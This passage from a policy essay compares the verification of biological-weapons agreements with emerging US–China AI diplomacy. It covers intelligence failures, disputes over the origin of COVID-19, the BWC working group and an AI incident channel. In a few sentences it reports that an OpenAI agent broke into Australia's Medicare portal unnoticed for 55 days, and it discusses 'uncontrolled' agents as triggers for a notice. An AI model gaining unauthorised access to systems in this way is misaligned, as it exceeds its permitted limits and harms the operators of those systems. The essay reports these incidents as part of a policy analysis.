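Western governments had therefore found the plant before it could enrich anything, and inspectors could confirm within weeks that it existed. The plant's size also gave some evidence of its purpose, which a laboratory's size seldom does. American officials argued that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for a weapon. Iran said the plant was a protected backup in case someone bombed its main one.

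### The origin of COVID-19

American agencies have studied the origin of COVID-19 since early 2020 and still disagree. Their latest known positions are in a National Intelligence Council memo of 17 January 2025, which the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit and describes in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation, adds the confidence levels.

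- The FBI thinks a research-related incident is more likely, with moderate confidence.
- The Department of Energy thinks the same, with low confidence.
- The CIA, which had been undecided, joined them in January 2025, also with low confidence.
- Four agencies that officials have never publicly named, and the National Intelligence Council itself, think natural contact with an infected animal is more likely. They held this view with low confidence in 2021.

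The memo also says that two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but officials blacked out their names. At least one other agency could not decide in 2023, and its current position is unclear.

Low confidence means that the evidence is scanty, fragmentary or of doubtful quality, and moderate confidence means that it is credible but not well enough corroborated. Counting the agencies on each side is therefore a poor way to settle the question. Despite their split, all the agencies judged in 2023 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all judged that nobody had genetically engineered it, according to the official summary quoted by Townhall.

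The CIA's changed assessment is weak evidence about the virus's origin. It came from a review of existing information, not new intelligence, according to an NBC report relayed by ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that President Biden's national security adviser ordered the review and that the departing CIA director told analysts to reach a more decisive view. The incoming director, John Ratcliffe, had already said publicly that he believed the virus came from a laboratory. Analysts who have to choose between two explanations will choose one even if the evidence has not improved.

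The agencies also seem to have made little effort to find better evidence. A National Intelligence Council memo of October 2023, quoted by Hart, recorded "No specific action planned" for the first two gaps on its list. According to the memo, information that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would help. China has released no such information. In December 2020 State Department officials drafted a cable asking China for consultations under Article V of the BWC, according to emails described in Rational Ground's *A Paper Trail of Trying to Look Under Rocks*.

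Both the early intelligence analysis of COVID-19's origin and its later publication have become political. Defence intelligence analysts were considering a laboratory origin by March 2020. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, a later analysis by the National Center for Medical Intelligence found it plausible that an engineered virus had escaped, but the 2021 public summary did not mention it. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released more records and alleged in ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* that Anthony Fauci, a former head of the US infectious-disease institute, had helped manipulate the assessments. Fauci had repeatedly denied misleading Congress or covering up the virus's origin. Nobody had independently verified the new documents, according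 to Çebi Demir's *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (2026).

### What Washington alleges now

The US State Department reports each year on whether other countries keep their arms-control commitments. The findings below come from its April 2025 report, which covers 2024.

| Country | American finding on the BWC | Evidence the department published | Reply |
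|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme; in violation | Renovation of a former Soviet weapons institute at Sergiyev Posad; yearly returns that omit its military sites | Dismissed an earlier edition for its "lack of any conclusive evidence" |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme; in violation | Ability to produce and genetically engineer agents; no yearly return since 1990 | Denied making biological weapons in 2015 and invited the US Congress to visit the institute in question |
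| China | Concerns about compliance; cannot tell whether it destroyed an old programme | Military research on toxins; two old sites it has never declared | Says it has never had such weapons and opposes them |
| Iran | Concerns about compliance | Toxin research at institutions with military links; two incomplete returns since 2011 | Says it has done only defensive studies |

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman replying to the charge against Russia. NDU Press (2023) cites the same finding from April 2021, so the charge dates back at least that far.

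The department accuses Russia and North Korea outright, but on Iran it admits that it has difficulty telling permitted research from forbidden work and does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open. Under the American definition, a state has a biological weapons programme only if its leaders approved one, so proving that a programme exists requires evidence of that approval, which laboratory equipment does not provide.

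Most of the published evidence would fit an innocent explanation. Russia may be renovating an institute to study natural diseases, and many countries send incomplete returns. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the report for offering little evidence. The department says it may provide more at a higher classification, so the secret case could be much stronger. Russia's refusal to let outsiders into its main military laboratories, together with the Soviet history, makes the accusation against Russia more believable than the one against Iran. But Buchanan and colleagues report that, over the past two years, specialists have become more aware of how uncertain their knowledge of state programmes is.

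Suspected programmes may also be less useful to the states running them than outsiders fear. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argued in October 2025 that better biotechnology does not automatically lead to new biological weapons programmes, because states have struggled to find an effective military use for these weapons and would suffer politically for having them. The Center for Global Security Research (2026) summarises their argument.

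American credibility suffered in June 2026, when Gabbard released files on American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and elsewhere. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, notes that the last two slides in the release came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing. Ukraine denied any violation, and Russian state media promoted the files. Other governments have less reason to trust secret American evidence about Russia when the United States publishes Russian claims as its own.

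The international network that monitors nuclear tests has the advantage of producing evidence that others can examine. No comparable network exists for secret biological work. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, citing a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by an international monitoring station in Kazakhstan, according to WSOC-TV's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*. China denied it. The head of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests said that neither its initial nor its later analyses had identified such a test, according to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). The dispute is unresolved, but both sides can argue about the same recording.

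### What corrected the errors

| Case | What agencies believed | What was true | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet programme | It existed, on a much smaller scale | Tens of thousands of staff | Two defectors and an admission | 14 years from the treaty's start to the first defector |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | A military accident | The same | Yeltsin, hidden medical evidence and a map of victims | 13 to 15 years |
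| Al-Qaeda | It wanted such weapons | An organised effort with trained scientists | Captured documents and sites | About two years from its start |
| Iraq, 2002 | An active programme | No evidence of one after 1996 | Invasion and search | Two years |
| Fordow | A secret enrichment plant | The same | Inspectors' visit | Two or three years from the start of construction |
| COVID-19 | Divided | Unknown | Nothing yet | Nearly seven years so far |
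| Russia and North Korea today | Offensive programmes | Not publicly confirmed | Nothing yet | Continuing |

Human sources gave some of the worst information in these cases as well as the best. Pasechnik had worked inside the Soviet programme, British officers could question him for as long as they liked, and Alibekov, who had held a different position, later supported his account. The American analysts who read Curveball's reports could not question him, and the apparent corroboration of his account was worthless. Recruiting more informants will therefore help only if agencies can test what they say.

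Dual-use equipment misled analysts in both directions. Biopreparat's factories looked like a drug industry, and Iraq's hydrogen trailers looked like weapons plants. When equipment fits both explanations, analysts' conclusions depend mostly on what they already believed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how strong this effect is:

new odds of guilt = old odds × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance if innocent)

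Suppose one analyst is 90% sure that a country has a programme (odds of 9 to 1), while a colleague thinks it only 10% likely (1 to 9). Both learn that the country has bought large fermenters, which is twice as likely if it has a programme. The first analyst's odds double to 18 to 1, or 95%, and the colleague's double to 2 to 9, or 18%. Moving the colleague from 10% to 90% would take evidence 81 times as likely if the country has a programme as if it doesn't. Evidence of an equipment purchase is almost never that strong, but an insider's account that has been tested might be.

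The same formula shows how an assumption can prevent analysts from learning from reassuring evidence. If they assume that a guilty government would hide everything, they should expect to find an empty site whether or not the government is guilty. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so finding one gives them no evidence of innocence. Some of the reasoning about Curveball's wall came close to making this assumption.

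### The programmes nobody has found

These cases are a biased sample, because most of the confirmed programmes came to light after a government lost a war, collapsed or changed. South Africa's chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, also became public largely because the government changed, through the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998. A programme in a stable state that nobody has invaded would be missing from the list.

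The public record can make intelligence agencies look better or worse at finding hidden programmes than they are. Suppose ten governments each have a hidden programme. Agencies find four, and two of the other six come to light through defections or revolutions. The public record then contains six programmes, of which agencies found four, or 67%, although they found only 40% of all ten. If agencies keep three of their four successes secret, the record contains three programmes, of which they found one, or 33%.

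False accusations are even harder to count. Iraq is the only accused government in the table whose territory the accuser later occupied and searched. If American agencies are wrong about another country in the same way, they may never find out.

### Surprises about foreign AI

Analysts can locate a large AI project much as they located Fordow, but its size is weaker evidence of its purpose than Fordow's was. There is little public evidence of how well governments have anticipated foreign AI progress, and none of the few relevant episodes is a clear test.

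- China and AlphaGo. Advisers to the Chinese government compared the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's Go program over a leading human player to the shock of the first Soviet satellite. China published a national AI strategy the following year. DeepMind had announced its method and an earlier victory two months before the match, so the surprise did not come from secrecy.

- American chip controls. The controls of October 2022 came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. US officials had correctly judged that computing would matter a great deal, but this did not require a forecast of any particular Chinese project.

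- Huawei's phone. In August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many people had thought possible under the controls. She told Congress that she was upset and had seen no evidence of production at scale. A Canadian company, TechInsights, identified the process by taking the phone apart. It had reported a similar Chinese chip a year earlier.

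- DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Chinese company's R1 model helped to wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day, and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. DeepSeek had shown a preview in November and described the underlying V3 model in a technical report in December. Investors were surprised, but that does not prove the agencies were, since nobody has published what they told the White House beforehand.

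In three of these cases, useful evidence was public before the surprise, as the WMD Commission thought it had been with al-Qaeda. This is encouraging for governments willing to read and test what foreign developers publish, but that approach is little help against a project that publishes nothing. No public case shows an intelligence service discovering or missing such a project.

Intent may be harder to discover in AI than in biology. Buchanan and colleagues ask whether adversaries' intentions about biological weapons are secrets, which someone knows and a spy can learn, or mysteries, which have no answer yet. When a company trains a general-purpose model, its government may not have decided whether to use the model for medicine, cyberattacks or both, so a source in the leader's office could report only that no decision had been made. Even a model's capabilities can be partly a mystery.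 OpenAI took weeks to discover that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and a foreign intelligence service would have known even less.

### How improvement would show

Agencies could start by writing down their judgements as probabilities and letting an independent body score them once the truth is known. A few dozen scored judgements could show whether agencies are generally too sure when they say "high confidence", which a single mistake such as Iraq cannot. If high confidence means 90%, about 36 of 40 such judgements should be right. The chance of 30 or fewer being right would be about 1 in 200, assuming the judgements were independent. The independent body could publish the scores even if the judgements stayed secret.

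Agencies may wait decades to learn the truth about a foreign biological laboratory, so they would have too few answers to score their judgments quickly. They could instead score smaller predictions, such as whether a building will open as a vaccine plant or whether a company will buy a certain machine. They could also measure how quickly they correct their mistakes. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports more than a year after the invasion of Iraq, so an agency that withdrew a bad source before anyone acted on it would have clearly improved. For COVID-19, progress would mean obtaining records or samples that show what the Wuhan laboratories held, not another agency changing its conclusion based on the old evidence.

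Analysts who track AI could learn much sooner how well their methods work. Every three months, they could forecast how the best Chinese models will score on a fixed set of tests six months later, and how many advanced chips Huawei will make. Kessler predicted that Huawei would make at most 200,000 in 2025, though some private analysts published much higher figures, partly because they counted chips made from stockpiled parts. The forecasts would need precise definitions, and a simple extrapolation from public data to compare them with. If secret sources do not help analysts beat the extrapolation, governments should be cautious about relying on those sources to police an agreement. Beating it would show only that analysts can follow companies that publish their models. A government could test the search for hidden projects by concealing a harmless one and timing how long its allies take to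 find it.

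## Can governments with conflicting interests reach and keep an agreement?

Good monitoring makes governments keep an agreement only if they expect to lose by cheating. If a government would gain 10 from undetected cheating and lose 30 from being caught, inspectors have to detect more than 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%, of violations to deter it.

That figure assumes the other members punish every violation they detect, but governments often hesitate to punish a country they trade with or fear. If members punish only half of the violations they detect, and the cheat otherwise keeps its gain, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% to deter cheating. If they punish fewer than a quarter, even perfect inspections cannot deter it.

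The gain from cheating can also change after everyone has signed. If AI became so useful to armies that the gain rose from 10 to 90, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 25% to 75%, and the same inspections might no longer be enough.

### When monitoring exposes a state to attack

More inspection makes it easier to check compliance, but inspectors also learn things that could help an enemy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built their theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) around this problem. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers either side. Where no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming, even though both would be better off if they made an agreement and kept it.

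The table gives an invented example. The agreement is worth 6 to each state, and detection has to exceed 25%, as before.

| Monitoring | Chance of detecting a violation | Loss from what the rival learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 10% | 0 | Cheating pays |
| Visits to declared sites | 20% | 3 | Cheating pays |
| Inspections anywhere | 40% | 8 | The agreement costs more than it is worth |

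None of the three works. But if inspectors could make the same checks while learning half as much, each state would lose 4 from inspections anywhere, and both would gain by signing. This is the main attraction of devices such as the network recorders that Cankaya and colleagues proposed, which give inspectors only fingerprints of the data. A heavier penalty would also help. If the loss from being caught rose from 30 to 100, the chance of detection would have to exceed only about 9%, and satellites would be enough.

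Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three arms races: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Iraq had reason to worry that inspectors might pass on what they learned. American and British forces began bombing the country on the day the UN inspectors left in December 1998, and newspapers reported soon after that American spies had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services.

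A biological inspector might learn which diseases a country cannot treat, while an AI inspector would learn where its data centres are and how they get their power, the information a government planning sabotage most wants. Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, therefore makes the rival less likely to admit inspectors. Anyone who wants both a threat of sabotage and a treaty with inspections has to explain how to prevent the inspectors' information from being used to choose targets.

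### Four years of talks on the BWC

The BWC's members have spent the past four years on proposals that would reveal hardly any secrets, and they still haven't agreed. In 2022, 21 years after talks on a protocol collapsed, they set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven subjects and has to report to a conference of all members in 2027. Under its draft report, members would create two permanent bodies.

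- A science mechanism would follow new developments in biology. Experts nominated by members, but acting as individuals, would report every year, and temporary groups could study particular topics.
- A cooperation mechanism would help members to get the peaceful benefits that Article X promises, such as training and disease surveillance. A small steering group would manage it, together with a voluntary trust fund.

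Neither body could inspect a laboratory. On verification, the draft provides only for another working group to continue the discussion.

Members treat the two mechanisms as a package. Many poorer countries care most about assistance. In August, delegates rearranged paragraphs so that the two texts matched. The group's chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, tried to settle both in December 2024. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint based partly on interviews with delegates, his plan seemed to have broad support but did not reach consensus.

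Under consensus, a proposal fails if any delegation objects. If each of the 189 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99 to the power of 189, or about 15%. The real odds are better because governments consult one another and most follow their allies, but one determined objector can still stop a text.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August 2026 session and promised to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. In August, however, the United States objected at least as often.

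| Dispute | Who wanted what | End of August |
|---|---|---|
| Export denials and sanctions | Cuba, Iran and Venezuela say American sanctions violate Article X. Exporting countries want to keep control of their own licences. | Delegates agreed part of a paragraph on transfers and left the rest open |
| Trust fund | The United States objected to donors from outside the treaty's membership. Every other delegation that spoke wanted them. | Open |
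| "Legally binding" | The United States questioned the words. India wanted any verification to treat all members equally. | Delegates agreed almost all the points that future talks on verification might cover |
| Yearly returns | Russia wanted members to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad. Iran and the United States asked for more time. | Agreed |

The dispute over exports is the oldest of these. A country that has been refused a fermenter may want an international body to review the refusal, but the exporter doesn't want that body to overrule its judgement about who might make weapons. Exporters also say they give plenty of help and don't block lawful sales. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because by 2024 only twelve members, along with the European Union and one international partnership, had filed reports on such assistance, according to *BWC Article X*.

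The seemingly minor dispute over the trust fund could leave the cooperation mechanism with little to spend. India reminded delegates that the original idea was compulsory payments from all members, and that negotiators had switched to voluntary contributions to win consensus. A voluntary fund needs rich donors, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not. American delegates did not make their objection clear, and CBW Events suspects that US policy has changed.

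Delegates even disagreed about whether to use the word "consensus". CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in February some wanted to say that members would choose the science body's broad themes "by consensus", while others thought the Working Group should not tell the 2027 conference how to decide. Meyer put the question aside in August so that other work could continue.

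By the end of August delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, counting passages accepted only in informal talks. In February they had formally accepted about 70%. This is progress, but the percentage makes the draft look closer to adoption than it is. No paragraph binds anyone until everyone accepts the whole report, and on the first day of the August session some delegations refused to confirm wording that had already passed in informal meetings. The remaining text also contains the hardest disputes. If there were eight, each with an independent 90% chance of being settled, the chance of settling them all would be 43%.

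The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Diplomats often save their concessions for the last days, so five days may be enough. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Meyer worries that even if delegates succeed, some decisions could wait until the 2032 conference unless the 2027 conference puts them into effect immediately.

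The draft postpones verification because members fear exposing secrets. That fear explains much less of the dispute over the two mechanisms, where members are arguing about money, trade and equal treatment, which better inspection technology would not settle.

Nearly 100 of the 128 countries in the UN treaty on conventional weapons wanted binding rules soon on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. On 21 November 2026, the members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Because the members decide by consensus, the least willing countries could determine how weak the agreement was. The countries that want binding rules could write their own treaty, as supporters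 of a landmine ban did in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty.

### How Washington and Beijing came to discuss AI

The United States and China can negotiate about AI without waiting for 187 other governments, but they had trouble agreeing on what to discuss. In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi met in California, and American officials left thinking that Xi took the idea of an emergency line for AI seriously. A large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 to follow up. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as an academic question and soon began discussing American export controls instead.

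Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan thinks Chinese officials suspect a trap whenever Washington proposes to limit a technology. They had some reason to, since the United States was already restricting China's access to chips. American officials were suspicious too. According to the newspaper, many in Washington now believe that China won better terms in earlier agreements by presenting itself as the weaker party.

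In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting in Peru that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance. The agreement may still hold, because neither leader has much to gain from letting software start a nuclear war. By the calculation above, almost any chance of discovery deters cheating when the gain from it is close to zero.

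Sullivan said the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. The administration changed course in spring 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company kept it from the public. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led them to discuss reviving the emergency line before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Seeing what a model could do evidently influenced the two governments more than the warnings in Geneva had, perhaps because hacking threatens banks and hospitals that each government already has to protect.

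Formal negotiations still had little support. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said at the time that almost no policymakers in Washington wanted them, because they saw AI as a race with one winner.

The US and China held their first AI dialogue under the current US administration in September, as part of their regular trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI".

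The next exchange was due in November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on the 19th, three days after the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and wanted AI always to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

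This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but its status is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks. The leaders could have written it down, since they issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks with Russia the same day. The word "involved" is also loose enough to cover an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the principle but wanted clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, because commanders in a hurry may come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

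It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate November session. On 20 November, Trump repeated that the two countries could work together on safeguards and added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

### What would trigger a warning

Bessent has described the incident channel as a way for each country to give prompt notice of serious incidents involving its own models. So if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese system, Washington would warn Beijing. Before the September summit he said the two sides had discussed agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by private groups, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The September announcements did not specify which incidents count, which offices would run the channel or what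 a notice must contain. On 11 November Bessent still gave no starting date or procedure (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)).

Specialists have suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese health portal in June instead of Australia's, the incident would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because the actual break-in caused no known serious harm.

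A low threshold would produce many notices about minor events, which would take up officials' time but also give them practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments get into the habit of talking before an emergency. With a high threshold, officials on both sides might use the channel for the first time during a crisis.

Triolo points out that neither government can pass on a warning it has not received. Each would need a domestic rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents, and technical staff who can judge the reports. These staff might work in an existing AI safety institute or a new regulator. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

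A numerical example shows why the domestic rule matters. Chinese officials find an American agent inside a hospital's computers and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They believe Washington would report 90% of accidents and would falsely describe 30% of attacks as accidents.

- If a notice arrives, the chance of an accident rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.
- If none arrives, it falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or about 13%.

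In this case a working channel makes silence look like evidence of an attack. But if American officials hear of only half of all accidents in time, they will report only 45% of them. If the Chinese know this, the channel gives them little information, because a notice raises the chance that an incident was an accident to only 60%, and silence lowers it to 44%. If they don't know it, they will mistake many accidents for attacks. This danger is realistic, since OpenAI took 55 days to notice its agent's break-in to the Australian portal.

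Governments may also withhold notices because a notice reveals something about the sender's security and perhaps about an unreleased model. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. The sender could report the affected system, the time and the steps it has taken to stop the agent, without explaining how the model works.

### Two parties or 189

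| | BWC Working Group | US–China talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that must agree | 189 | 2 |
| Shared fear | All disown biological weapons, but some accuse others of having them | Hacking and uncontrolled agents; less agreement about superintelligence |
| Cost of disclosure | Low for the two mechanisms, high for inspections | Moderate for a warning, high for limits on training |
| Domestic support | Little public attention | Both leaders approve of talks; Trump opposes binding limits |

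The American and Chinese governments took only about four months, from May to September, to turn an idea for an emergency line into an announcement. Having only two parties must have helped, but the two governments also agreed to very little. The announcements on AI are a few sentences long, while BWC delegates have been negotiating the membership, money and powers of two organisations. It would be fairer to compare the BWC talks with the time Washington and Beijing need to define an incident and name the offices at each end of the line, which they have not finished doing.

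A two-party arrangement also leaves out victims such as Australia, and a developer in a third country may cause the next incident. The BWC's procedure is slow, but it includes nearly every state in which a dangerous laboratory might operate.

Shared fear seems to have mattered more than trust. The two governments distrusted each other in September 2026 about as much as they had in Geneva, but both could see the danger that Mythos had revealed. No comparable event in biology has united governments. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments still argue about its origin, which has given them another reason to accuse one another. In August, Meyer told delegates about recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature, but the disputes over funding and exports continued.

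American and Chinese fears in the AI talks overlap only partly. American companies are racing to build AI that can do any intellectual task, while Chinese policy has focused on using AI across the economy. Sullivan thinks this is why the risk of losing control of AI seemed abstract to Chinese officials. Others in Washington suspect that China is hiding its real ambitions. If Sullivan is right, Beijing might give up fairly little by accepting limits on the most advanced models. It could also reasonably ask why it should help solve a problem that American companies are creating.

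In both fields, disclosure is riskier for governments under the ambitious proposals than under the modest ones. Governments can set up a science committee or warn each other about a rogue agent with almost no monitoring of a rival. An inspected ban would have to satisfy Coe and Vaynman's two conditions, and neither the BWC's members nor the two AI powers have begun to negotiate such a ban.

Domestic support affects both whether governments sign an agreement and whether it lasts. A US president can set up a channel without Senate approval of a treaty, but the next president can neglect it just as easily, as happened to Biden's dialogue. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Chan thinks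 Trump allows the talks because Trump believes the United States is ahead. Trump's support might disappear if China caught up.

The AI talks also depend on trade relations. The September dialogue took place within the trade negotiations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce lapses, either side could suspend the AI talks in protest at little loss to itself, just when an accident would be easiest to misread.

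### Do narrow agreements lead to larger ones?

Sisson expects no breakthrough soon but thinks even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for more cooperation. Sullivan likewise described the 2024 nuclear statement as "a breaking of the seal". An incident channel could help because officials would learn whom to call, companies would have to record incidents in a form that a later treaty could use, and each government would see whether the other's notices were honest.

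Sceptics worry that a narrow agreement relieves the pressure for a larger one. Leaders can hold a ceremony and announce "guardrails", and the public may think the problem is under control. Officials maintaining the channel also have less time to negotiate anything else.

Optimists and pessimists can both point to historical examples, and sometimes to the same one, such as the 1963 nuclear test ban. In June of that year, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and agreements on nuclear proliferation and missiles followed within a decade. But the test ban still allowed underground explosions. With less fallout to worry about, the public lost interest, and a complete ban did not open for signature until 1996 and is still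 not in force.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has a similarly mixed record. Negotiators dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons because a ban on biological weapons alone was easier to achieve. This narrow agreement does not seem to have prevented a broader one, since a chemical weapons treaty with inspectors followed two decades later, but the BWC still has no inspectors.

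Whether this risk is worth taking depends on the chance of getting the larger agreement anyway. Let n be the value of the narrow agreement and N the value of the large one. If the narrow agreement changes the chance of the large one from a to b, it is worth having as long as

n > (a − b) × N

If a treaty limiting frontier AI were worth 20 times as much as an incident channel, the channel would be a mistake only if it lowered the chance of the treaty by more than 5 percentage points. It could not do that much harm if the chance was below 5% to begin with. Chan calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). If he is right, sceptics have little to lose from the channel. Their worry is more serious in biology, because many members already want verification and could use a report adopted in December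 as a reason to put it off for years.

The next two years should provide some evidence of whether the incident channel is leading to something larger. It would be a good sign if both governments defined in writing what counts as an incident, required their companies to report incidents, and kept sending notices during trade disputes. Agreement on a further commitment that can be checked, such as a shared test for new models, would be stronger evidence. The sceptics will look right if officials instead cite the channel as a reason to reject limits, or if the dialogue still has the same agenda in 2028. For the BWC, it would be a good sign if the new working group on verification got a deadline and permission to draft binding text.

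Historians could also study whether signing a narrow agreement makes rivals more likely to sign others later. Rivals that sign one are usually on better terms already, so they would probably sign more anyway. Historians would therefore learn more by comparing the later records of rivals that signed with those of rivals that came close but failed for an unrelated reason, such as a leader's illness or an election.
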